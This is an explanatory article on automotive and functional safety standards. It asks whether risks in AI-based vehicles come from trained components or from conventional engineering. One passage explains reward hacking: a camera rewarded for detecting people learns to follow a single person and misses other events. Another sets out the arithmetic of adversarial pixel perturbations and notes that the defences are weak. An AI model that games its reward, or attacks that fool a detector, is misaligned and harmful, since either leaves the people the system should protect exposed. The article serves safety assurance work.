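# Which risks come from AI components and which from conventional safety and systems engineering

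## How safety engineering classifies the causes of harm

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that tries to keep technical systems from hurting people. Its practitioners look for hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. They trace each hazard to its possible causes and then remove or contain those causes. The field's basic classification of causes is older than the wide use of machine learning. Many of the systems it deals with now contain a trained component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data and not from rules that people wrote. ("AI component" means the same thing here.)

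When a system with a trained component causes harm, the cause may be that component or something engineers have known about for decades. An AI-specific risk exists because a trained component performs some function, and it would disappear if something else performed that function adequately. An inherited risk is one that the system would carry however engineers built the function, or one that arises from ordinary hardware, software, integration, operation or management. Engineers disagree about how much of the risk is of each kind. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper from TU Braunschweig and several German companies, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that AI components carry specific risks and that conventional engineering rigour remains necessary for safety. Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from road vehicles, for which the International Organization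 for Standardization (ISO) sets out the categories in three documents.

Take a car that drives itself along a town street at dusk. A woman is crouching in the lane to pick up her shopping. The car does not brake, and it hits her. At least four different histories could lead to this accident:

- A chip in the brake controller burns out a second earlier, and the command never reaches the brakes.
- Every chip works, but a programmer's mistake makes the controller drop a brake request whenever another message arrives in the same millisecond.
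- Hardware and code do exactly what the engineers asked, and the engineers asked only for braking in front of people who stand, walk or run.
- The requirement does cover people who crouch, nothing has broken and the code has no bug, but the detector, a neural network trained on street images, rates the shape in the road as more likely a bag than a person.

The injury is the same in each accident, but the repair differs. Only the accident in which the detector mistook her for a bag is AI-specific, because it is the only one that would be prevented by replacing the network with another adequate way of finding people. The test has a weakness, because there may be no adequate way to find people in camera images without a trained component. In that case, the test relies on a comparison with a car that nobody can build.

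### Faults: something broke, or someone built it wrong

Functional safety, the subject of the ISO 26262 series, covers both a burnt-out chip and a programming mistake. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the series to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, including their interactions. In functional safety, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail.

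A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown. Engineers can't predict when a given chip will fail, but they can measure how often chips of that type fail and use that rate in their calculations. Redundancy is the usual remedy. Suppose each of two brake channels has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. If one failure in every hundred has a cause that affects both channels, such as a voltage surge, that probability rises to about one in ten million, a thousand times higher.

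A common-cause failure occurs when one circumstance defeats two parts that engineers expected to fail independently. ISO gives the example of a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors and enters a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong together, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system doesn't detect the fault.

A systematic fault is a defect in specification, design, code or process. It recurs whenever its conditions recur, in every car that has it. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedure or documents can remove it, according to Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a company guide to the standard. A second copy of the same code does not protect against the fault, because it contains the same mistake. Systematic faults have no natural failure rate to use in calculations, so developers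 must rely on disciplined effort to address them. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements on four automotive safety integrity levels, A to D, and D, the strictest, requires the most effort from developers. Developers may split a requirement between two redundant elements and work to a lower level on each, provided that the elements are sufficiently independent.

### Insufficiencies: everything works and someone still gets hurt

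The incomplete requirement and the misjudged shape in the road fit badly into this scheme. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, but the car did not depart from its intended function in either case.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers know as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. It calls the shortcomings that can cause them functional insufficiencies and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a requirement that is missing, incomplete or wrong for the situations the system meets. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit of a component that contributes to a hazard under certain conditions. ISO applies the first kind to both the whole vehicle and its individual electronic elements, but the second only to the elements.

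Performance insufficiencies can occur with or without AI. A radar whose range is too short for the car's speed has one, and so may a camera behind a windscreen with poor optical properties, even if neither contains a trained component. ISO notes that the typical causes (failing to perceive the surroundings correctly, lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and unexpected decisions by an algorithm) are particularly relevant to machine learning, so the category is larger where trained components are present.

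An insufficiency can remain in a car for years without causing harm. A triggering condition is the external circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour, which in the example is a person low to the ground, perhaps together with the fading light. Triggering conditions include misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver not paying attention in a car that still needs supervision, or believing that the automation is on when it is off. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate abuse, cyberattacks, or functions with well-established safety methods, such as airbags.

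ISO distinguishes insufficiencies from systematic faults because the measures against them differ. It concedes that an insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, since both recur when their conditions recur and both result from human decisions. But an engineer can fix a coding mistake by correcting the line, while a detector that misses some pedestrians may have no line to correct. Engineers instead improve the sensors, restrict where the function may operate, have the system hand control back to the driver in time, or drive many more test kilometres to look for conditions they had not thought of.

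Like a hardware fault, the detector's miss has a measurable rate over a large set of images, but like a bug, it will normally recur when the unchanged network is given the same image. The border between fault and insufficiency therefore depends a good deal on how engineers divide their work. Two analysts could classify the same missing requirement differently. It is a systematic fault if the engineers intended the car to stop for everyone and someone wrote that intention down wrongly, but an insufficiency of specification if nobody ever thought of people who crouch. Any count of accidents by cause has the same ambiguity.

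### What the AI document adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is quicker to produce and less formal than a full international standard. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements", where an AI element may be the trained model or the AI system that contains it. In the braking example, the network's low score for a crouching woman is an output insufficiency. A conversion tool that corrupts the network's parameters on the way into the car would produce a systematic error, and a memory fault in the chip that runs the network would produce a random hardware error.

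This is the older classification applied to AI components. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) reproduces a March 2023 draft of the scope, which still used the older terms: functional insufficiencies, "classic systematic faults" and random hardware faults. The published document tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its insufficiencies. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some simple AI technologies.

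ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety life cycle for AI elements, requirements on datasets and a causal model of how errors in an AI system arise. It also covers systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, since ISO 21448 concerns functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. For example, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, a large task that belongs to the vehicle-level work under the other standards. A developer who starts with ISO/PAS 8800 therefore needs results that conventional safety engineers have already produced.

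An example from UL, the testing and certification company, shows how hard it can be to classify a cause as either an AI problem or a conventional engineering one. Somebody specifies a training dataset incompletely, and it contains no examples of a certain animal. When that animal appears on the road, the network misses or misclassifies it. UL calls the animal's presence the triggering condition and the underlying cause an insufficiency of specification. The hazardous output comes from a trained model, but the omission is a human error, similar to those engineers find in bad requirements documents. It is also specific to AI in one respect, because the dataset with the gap exists only because the component learns from data.

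All three documents are up for revision, so these terms may change. Work on a new ISO 26262 vocabulary began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry at DIN, the German standards institute. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was at working-draft stage on 3 March 2026. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and its catalogue shows that it did the same for ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 February 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 seems set to become a series of full standards. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered the project for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and it plans a second part on general requirements and the safety life cycle. Experts began a companion report in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

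The scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors", whereas the 2024 document separates three causes. According to Ansys' software manual *ISO 26262 Definitions*, ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. A missed pedestrian is an error in that sense even though nothing has broken, because the output does not match the true value. The word "error" could therefore cover all three causes, and it is not yet clear how the new vocabulary will separate them.

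### Which systems count as AI

The number of AI-specific risks also depends on what counts as AI. ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as a construct that uses logical or arithmetical operations to generate an inference or prediction from its input "without being completely defined by human knowledge". An AI system is an item or element that uses at least one such model. Nolte and colleagues adopt this definition because it gives a property that distinguishes AI systems from conventional ones. They read it as including all machine learning and older expert systems that draw logical conclusions from a knowledge base, but excluding software that only applies pre-defined rules. Including expert systems is debatable because people usually wrote those knowledge bases by hand. The term "trained component" is narrower and excludes expert systems.

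The EU's 2024 AI Act uses a wider definition. It covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Nolte and colleagues object that the Act does not define the degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness, and that any sufficiently complex rule-based program could be said to infer. Recital 12 of the Act weakens this objection by excluding systems that only execute rules written by people. However, a recital guides the interpretation of a law and is not binding.

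ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary from ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, has a similar problem. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for human-defined objectives, which also describes a great deal of ordinary software. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines an AI model as a model used in an AI system, so that definition still depends on what counts as an AI system.

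Whether a harm is classified as an AI failure depends on how broadly AI is defined. Suppose a hand-written program brakes whenever a radar reading falls below a fixed distance, and an engineer sets the distance too short. Under a broad enough definition, the program is AI and the resulting crash is an AI failure, but under the definition in ISO/PAS 8800 it is an ordinary design mistake.

### The order of engineering work

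Each of these causes enters at some stage of development, and systems engineering is the discipline that organises those stages. Engineering rigour here means working in a disciplined way and keeping the work traceable from the first statement of need to the last report from the field.

The work starts with stakeholder needs, meaning what customers, lawmakers and the public expect of the car. Nolte and colleagues want engineers to record the sources of these needs, such as traffic law and technical standards, in a structured form so that anyone can trace a later requirement to its origin. Engineers then define the operational design domain, which is the set of road types, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated car is meant to work. A public street is an open context, meaning that nobody can list all its possible situations at design time, so any definition of the domain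 contains assumptions. Good practice keeps this part of the analysis neutral about technology, leaving open, for example, whether a neural network will detect pedestrians.

Engineers then identify hazards and estimate how likely and severe the consequences are. They can do this in terms of behaviour alone ("the car holds its speed towards a person in the lane") before they know whether a broken chip, a bug, a gap in the specification or a weak detector would cause it. They use the hazards to derive requirements for the system, its hardware and its software.

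Trained components disrupt the safety engineering routine at the requirements stage, where a conventional component would have a written functional specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, explains that the specification of a learning component is a set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

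Design comes next, then integration, when engineers join parts that may work well alone but conflict when combined. ISO's example is a parking brake that engages while the automated driving function is active. Verification checks that the engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that the specified system serves its safety purpose. In the case of the crouching woman, if the requirement mentioned only upright people, the car would have passed verification, and only validation could have revealed the gap. ISO 26262 arranges these stages as a V, with requirements and design on the descending arm, implementation at the bottom and tests on the ascending arm.

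Two further activities, change control and field monitoring, continue after release. Under change control, engineers start every modification from a baseline, an approved and recorded version of the work, and document what they alter. Otherwise, a new camera or a retrained network can invalidate earlier tests without anyone noticing. In field monitoring, engineers look for evidence that an assumption made at the start was wrong. If they find it, they should reassess the risk and update the cars. Nolte and colleagues add that in severe cases engineers should ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem. In practice, engineers return to earlier stages much more than this order suggests.

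A safety case brings the results together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. (The broader term, assurance case, also covers arguments about properties other than safety.) UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is based on safety cases and requires both evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach. ISO considers AI techniques too varied and fast-changing for one set of detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable.

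The table places the causes in this sequence, together with some neighbouring ones that ISO assigns to other documents.

| Cause | Stage at which it typically enters | Is anything broken? | Document that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | Operation, as parts fail physically | Yes, a physical part | ISO 26262 |
| Systematic fault | Requirements, design, coding, production or maintenance | Yes, the design or process is defective | ISO 26262 |
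| Insufficiency of specification | Stakeholder needs, operating conditions or requirements | No | ISO 21448 |
| Performance insufficiency of a sensor or conventional algorithm | Design and choice of components | No | ISO 21448 |
| Output insufficiency of an AI element | Data requirements, data collection or training | No | ISO/PAS 8800, extending ISO 21448 |
| Systematic error of an AI element | Development tools, training code or installation in the vehicle | Yes, the tool, code or process is defective | ISO/PAS 8800, tailoring ISO 26262 |
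| Random hardware error of an AI element | Operation, in the chip that stores or runs the model | Yes, a physical part | ISO/PAS 8800, tailoring ISO 26262 |
| Confusing human–machine interface | Design of the interface | No | ISO 21448; European Statement of Principles on human–machine interface |
| Attack on a security vulnerability | Design or coding, then exploited in operation | Often a security defect | ISO/SAE 21434 |
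| Direct harm from a technology, such as a lidar beam that injures an eye | Choice of technology | Not necessarily | Specific standards such as IEC 60825 |

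## The case that trained components fail in ways of their own

ISO/PAS 8800 fits the errors of AI elements into existing engineering categories. Some engineers see a deeper break, less in the categories than in the methods that go with them. In conventional engineering, somebody writes down what a part must do, a reviewer can read how it does it, and a repair changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Each of these is harder with a trained component. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, explains in detail how this happens. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued it word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

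### Examples in place of rules

A learning component is harder to check because, as the National Academies point out, its specification is a set of examples. An engineer can trace a conventional requirement to the code that meets it and the test that confirms it. Some industrial standards make this possible even for detecting people. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions that such a standard may require a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance. "Detect all pedestrians" can't be broken down this way, and TR 5469 illustrates the difficulty with a person in a wheelchair. The training images may include wheelchair users, but no written requirement covers detecting them, so an engineer has nothing to trace to code or a test.

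Developers also specify behaviour through a score. In supervised learning this is a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong each output is. In reinforcement learning it is a reward for good outcomes. Training adjusts the component's parameters to improve the score, whether or not the score captures what the developers wanted. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera that sweeps an area and earns a reward for detecting people. The camera can score very well by following one person, and it may then miss a critical event elsewhere. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Engineers can also give a conventional controller a bad target, but somebody has to write the rule "follow the first person you find", so a colleague can read it and object.

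Gaps in the data, like the missing animal in UL's example, are a related problem. Adding data does not necessarily help, because extra examples of common situations can make the model fit rare ones less well. ISO and IEC suggest that developers should sometimes include rare, dangerous events in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency, but developers can do this only for events that somebody has thought of.

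The examples may also be labelled incorrectly. In supervised learning, people usually label the images by hand, and the same kind of labels is used for training and testing. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, point out that labelling errors therefore damage both the model and the evidence about it. Suppose a set of test images shows 100,000 people. The labellers overlook 1,000 of them, mostly in deep shadow, and the detector misses 900 of those 1,000 along with 100 others. The detector has missed 1% of the people, but the test counts only the 99,000 with labels, of whom the detector missed 100, so the measured miss rate is about 0.1%. This is a common-cause failure because the shadows led to errors in both the detector and the labels used to test it. Computer-generated images avoid most labelling errors, but they may not resemble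 the streets where the car will drive.

### Small changes, new conditions and false confidence

A trained component can also fail on inputs that look much like those it handled well. Researchers can calculate changes to a picture that are invisible to people but make an image classifier give a completely different output. They have also changed classifiers' outputs by putting stickers on real objects. Changes that cause errors in one network often cause errors in networks with different designs.

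A weighted sum shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose a detector multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, the sum rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only about 0.01. This fits an observation in TR 5469 that the models most exposed to such attacks are generally robust against noise.

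Researchers disagree about the cause of this sensitivity. Nolte and colleagues attribute it to the strong nonlinearity of neural networks, which also lets them approximate almost any relationship between inputs and outputs. ISO and IEC cite work by Goodfellow and colleagues suggesting that nonlinear components make a model less susceptible but require more computation. The available defences are partial. Developers can train a network on manipulated examples or filter its inputs, but TR 5469 lists cases in which two well-known filters failed, and combining several networks did not always help either. Mathematicians can prove that no change within a small region around one image will alter the output, but the method doesn't yet scale to large networks or to the whole range of possible images.

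The safety risk depends largely on whether anyone would mount such an attack. ISO and IEC consider it possible for sensor noise or a hardware fault to produce a harmful change by chance, but the arithmetic of the weighted sum suggests that such changes are much rarer without an attacker.

Changing conditions are a more ordinary threat. ISO and IEC distinguish two forms:

- **Data drift** occurs when the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because a technician has fitted a new sensor with a different bias voltage or because the season has changed.
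- **Concept drift** occurs when the right answer for the same input changes. Their example is a model that judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, the sensor readings stay the same but the old distances are too short.

Neither example is unique to AI. A hand-written table of safe distances would also become wrong if the machine ran faster. But the engineer who wrote the table presumably recorded the machine speed it assumed, so change control can check that assumption when the speed changes. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that a trained component's assumptions are implicit in its architecture and training data. There may be no record, for example, that all the images came from one model of camera.

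Developers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. Burton and Herd find such detectors hard to rely on in a safety argument. Developers must first define which inputs count as normal, the same definition that was missing from the requirements. Abnormal inputs are rare, so developers have few to test the detector on. When the network fails on one, engineers may be unable to tell whether the input's abnormality caused the failure.

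The network's own confidence may stay high in such cases. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into percentages with the softmax function, which gives class *k* with score *z*ₖ the share exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). If the only classes are "bag" and "person", and the crouching woman gets scores of 4 and 1 respectively, the share for "bag" is 95%. That percentage follows from the formula, and nobody has shown that the network is right 95% of the time when it produces such a figure. The shares must also add up to 100% over the network's classes, so a deer would be classified as part bag and part person, possibly with high confidence in one of them. Burton and Herd explain that the mathematical guarantees of learning theory require enough independent samples and the same distribution in training and in use. Street driving often violates these conditions, so developers need separate evidence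 before they let the car act on the percentages.

### Internals that nobody can read, and repairs that spread

When conventional software fails, an engineer can trace the decision back through the code. The equivalent of that code in a neural network is a very large set of numbers, up to trillions in the largest models according to Nolte and colleagues, and no individual number stands for a rule. Developers use maps of the image regions that most influenced an output to find mistakes, but each map covers a single decision and never explains it completely. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex at the current stage of research.

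Trained components are hard to review because of their learned parameters. The program that multiplies and adds those parameters is ordinary code, which ISO and IEC compare to a software library that engineers can review in the usual way. If a model is simple enough for a person to set its parameters by hand, or to check them after training, ISO and IEC would apply existing safety standards to all of it. They also note that some models considered readable, such as decision trees, soon become too large to follow in real applications. Readability is therefore a matter of degree, and a trained component with few parameters may not have this problem at all.

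Trained components are also harder to repair, because the measures against different hazards all share the same parameters. In a conventional system, engineers design a separate measure against each hazard and try to keep them independent so that they can test each one by itself. Suppose that engineers add 5,000 images of crouching people and retrain the detector. It now finds 200 crouching people in the test set that it used to miss, but it misses 50 cyclists that it used to find. The overall miss rate has fallen, but the hazard to cyclists has grown. Changes to conventional code cause regressions too, but programmers can often show from the code's structure which functions a change can affect.

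Many developers start from a general-purpose network that somebody else has trained and then fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own task. In conventional engineering, a supplier's evidence about a part would carry over to the finished product. Ullrich and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes the weights, respecifies the behaviour and makes all the earlier proofs and validations obsolete. This is a sound rule for safety claims, since nobody can say in advance which old results still hold. The earlier tests are still useful, because engineers can run them again on the new version. Burton and Herd ask for evidence that an update which improves one property does not unacceptably degrade another.

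### Burton and Herd's model of where the uncertainty comes from

Burton and Herd, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, connect these mechanisms in one model. They start from a contract. For every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A* about the operating conditions and the rest of the car, the output *M*(*i*) of the model must meet a guarantee *G*, for example that it locates each dangerous object to within 20 cm. No realistic model achieves this for every input, so they replace the absolute demand with a probability:

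P( *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) | *A*(*i*) ) ≥ *AC*

Here *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the success rate that the safety engineers require. The probability depends on how often each input occurs on the road, and nobody knows those frequencies exactly for a public street. Developers estimate the failure rate from a sample, typically counting every test image equally. Burton and Herd call the difference between this estimate and the true rate in operation the assurance gap.

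The failure rate in operation can differ greatly from the measured rate even when the test is flawless. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of daylight images and 2% of images at dusk. If 5% of the test images are from dusk, the measured failure rate is about 0.2%. If the cars do 30% of their driving at dusk, the rate in operation is about 0.67%, more than three times as high, although the network has not changed.

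Burton and Herd trace the uncertainty to three layers:

- **Input space and task.** The street is complicated and so is the job of deciding what counts as a person in it. A requirement that covers only upright people originates here. Burton and Herd speak of a semantic gap between what people intend and what they manage to specify.
- **Data.** The images are a limited and partly inaccurate sample of the street. Like UL, Burton and Herd count a gap in the dataset as an insufficiency of specification, even if the written requirements are complete.
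- **Model.** The network has to suit the difficulty of the task. A very complex model for a simple task may fit irrelevant noise, while a model that is too simple for a difficult task ignores relationships that matter. Performance insufficiencies such as poor robustness and poor generalisation appear in this layer.

The layers correspond to the uncertainty that Burton and Herd find in any autonomous system, with or without AI: an unpredictable environment, imperfect observations of it, and a technical system that has to decide from those observations. Nolte and colleagues use this parallel to identify what is specific to AI. In their view, a conventional system that has to work in the same open context faces the same input space, and others extend this argument to most of the risk. Nolte and colleagues consider class labels, the distribution of classes, arguments about whether a dataset covers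 the input space, and the model's behaviour to be very specific to AI.

This division is convincing, but the layers are not independent. Developers can only judge whether a dataset is representative by comparing it with a definition of the input space. If that definition is poor, nothing they do in the two AI-specific layers will make up for it. Burton and Herd suggest changing the requirement in some cases. If engineers require the car to detect all obstacles, it no longer has to classify the woman in the road as a pedestrian to brake for her.

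*Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats each layer of the model as a continuum, on which some trained components are much easier to assure than others. It cites a 2021 case in which Burton and colleagues made a convincing and comprehensive safety argument for a simple function that used a simple learning technique. The claim that trained components differ sharply from conventional ones is therefore strongest for large networks that do complicated tasks in open environments.

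### Random, systematic or something else

Safety engineers have mature methods for random hardware faults and for systematic faults. The missed pedestrian example showed that a model error resembles both, so developers' choice of methods matters.

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) builds on the resemblance to hardware by proposing to manage AI systems with classic reliability measures, including the failure rate and the mean time between failures. It defines a failure as any deviation from expected performance. The paper adapts these measures in two ways. It calls AI systems "better than new" because developers intend each new version of a model to outperform the last, while repair returns a worn machine to roughly its old condition. It also cites a statistical model that adds a falling failure rate, for defects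 that developers gradually remove, to a constant one, for errors that they can't remove.

If this view is right, assurance is mainly measurement. A developer would set a maximum failure rate, collect enough operating hours and watch the trend. This approach suits some failures well. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate it with system status data from platforms such as OpenAI's, which show when a service is down or degraded but would not normally show when a running service gives a wrong answer. The idea that updates leave a system better than new is also optimistic, because retraining can break what used to work.

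In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) rejects the analogy with hardware because software failures are systematic. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. The cause is a design mistake, though the failure may look like bad luck. Khlaaf argues that AI systems fail systematically in the same sense. A method that assumes random failure will therefore miss the design decisions behind these failures, as well as harms that arise when parts that all work interact.

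On this view, a developer has to find out why the detector misses crouching people and correct the dataset or requirement that caused the problem. Khlaaf recommends assessing the risk of the whole system within a defined operational design domain, and considers this especially urgent for general-purpose models, which have no defined domain.

Khlaaf's argument goes too far in counting failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) among the unsuitable hardware methods. In an FMEA, engineers list the ways in which each element can fail and work out the consequences. The method doesn't require the failures to be random, and ISO and IEC recommend a version for the training process, to look for sources of bias. Salay and colleagues have proposed another version for classifiers, which Burton and Herd cite with approval. Khlaaf's objection holds against hardware failure rates but is weaker against hardware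 engineering techniques in general.

A third answer is that a model error is neither a random nor a systematic fault. Burton and Herd come close to this position. They build on the functional insufficiencies of ISO 21448 and assume that a separate argument will deal with random and systematic faults. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes a new type of uncertainty, beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments, when systems work in complex and incompletely defined environments. Developers who accept a third category have to show that they have looked for insufficiencies, reduced them, and protected the car against those that remain. They also have to keep checking for insufficiencies after release. The safety case therefore needs an additional argument, with its own evidence and acceptance criterion.

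The two sides are partly answering different questions. Khlaaf's answer concerns the cause of an error, and the case for calling the error systematic is strong. A rate describes how often the car meets the conditions that expose the error. Many trained networks are deterministic once training has ended, so the randomness comes from what the car encounters. Engineers can still estimate an error rate for such a network. ISO and IEC accept a statistical confidence interval for that rate, though not a hard upper bound, if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in operation.

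That proviso limits what borrowed reliability figures can prove. Burton and Herd, following a scheme by Dow, sort uncertainty into four levels. The lowest is randomness, and the next is how strong a belief the evidence supports, as expressed in a confidence interval. The upper two are how complete that evidence is and whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. A failure rate with a narrow confidence interval settles the lower two levels but may leave the upper two unresolved. How much further testing can go is also disputed.

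The classification also affects redundancy. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and the misses are random and independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million. But if neither training set includes crouching people, both detectors may miss every crouching person. If they do, and one person in 20,000 is crouching, the joint miss rate is at least 50 times higher than one in a million. A developer who treats model errors as systematic would expect shared misses and examine what the two training sets have in common.

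### Where general safety standards draw the line

TR 5469 applies to AI in any industry. It draws on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electrical and programmable systems. When they published it, ISO and IEC noted that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it. TR 5469 proposes classifying AI by whether existing standards can cover the technology and how close it is to the safety function.

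They divide the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but additional requirements, methods and tests can close the gap. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. A single component can span more than one class. The software libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III. The classes depend on whether engineers can show that a technology has the required safety properties, and by that measure a good deal of AI counts as conventional.

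The other question has six possible answers. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that stops a press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses a worn sensor in the stopping system |
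| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the stopping rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the press has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A production planner in an isolated part of the computer |

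At level D, existing standards apply to every class of technology because the AI is segregated from the safety function. ISO and IEC allow components to keep learning in operation only at this level. Class III technology has no accepted route to approval above level D.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, because existing general standards for functional safety do not comprehensively cover requirements for safety-critical AI systems, which makes it hard for industry to adopt the technology, according to BSI, the British standards body. The successor has at least three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for the part with the requirements, gives 26 February 2025 as the start of work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposes a second part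 with guidance. The third part gives examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft, an early text on which national bodies comment and vote, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. BSI still lists TR 5469, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current.

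The requirements in the first part are meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. The drafters thus accept that trained components need their own rules, which they add to the conventional ones.

### Where the traditional safety case falls short

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shifts the argument from components to safety cases. It reviews 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments. According to the paper, a traditional case in aviation or nuclear power begins with a precise specification. Engineers identify the hazards, break the main claim into claims about components and processes, and support each of these with design checks, tests or proofs. Once they have validated the system, the case stays largely stable until the next design change.

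Lee and colleagues, writing mainly about generative models, argue that this logic is not sufficient on its own for AI. Developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what the models can do. A model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, tools and documents that surround it, so evidence about the model alone is weak evidence about the product. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against, so developers instead show that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Finally, a company may build its product on another firm's model, which that firm can change without notice. If the model changes, the company's safety case was written for a configuration it no longer has.

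They concede that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilistic risk, human operators, incomplete observation and drift in operation, so uncertainty is not new. In their view, the difference is that "the locus and timing of uncertainty is shifted": developers learn essential facts about the system during evaluation and use, later than they would in a traditional safety case.

How far this argument applies depends on the product. A car maker that trains its own pedestrian detector and freezes it before release controls the configuration, and its testers can establish whether there was a person in the road. Suppliers changing parts without telling the customer is also an old problem, for which engineers have change control and contracts. The argument is strongest for a company that rents a general-purpose model and builds a service on it. For such systems, Lee and colleagues want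 developers to link the claims in the safety case to live measurements and to regenerate both the claims and the evidence whenever the model changes.

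## The case that most of the risk comes from the task, the system and the organisation

Lee and colleagues concede that safety engineers dealt with uncertainty long before AI. Other engineers build on that point to argue that much of the danger in an automated car or an AI-based service would exist whatever technology its makers chose, because streets are unpredictable, the parts of large systems interfere with one another, and companies cut corners. Two groups hold this view for different reasons. Automotive engineers such as Nolte and colleagues separate the sources of risk and find that many have nothing to do with AI. System safety researchers, who follow Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treat safety as a property of the whole system and distrust attempts to blame an accident on one part.

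### An open street is uncertain for any car

Nolte and colleagues start with a car that has to drive in an open context. Its surroundings are unpredictable and its sensors are imperfect, no matter how engineers build the part that makes the decisions. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a car with hand-written driving rules will follow her signal only if the engineers anticipated police officers directing traffic.

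ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Burton and Herd wrote about uncertainty over whether a safety claim is true, and Nolte and colleagues translate this uncertainty into residual risk, the risk that remains after engineers have taken all their measures. Engineers can reduce residual risk but never eliminate it, because an open world always contains situations they did not foresee. They have to show that society would accept the remaining risk, whether or not the car uses AI.

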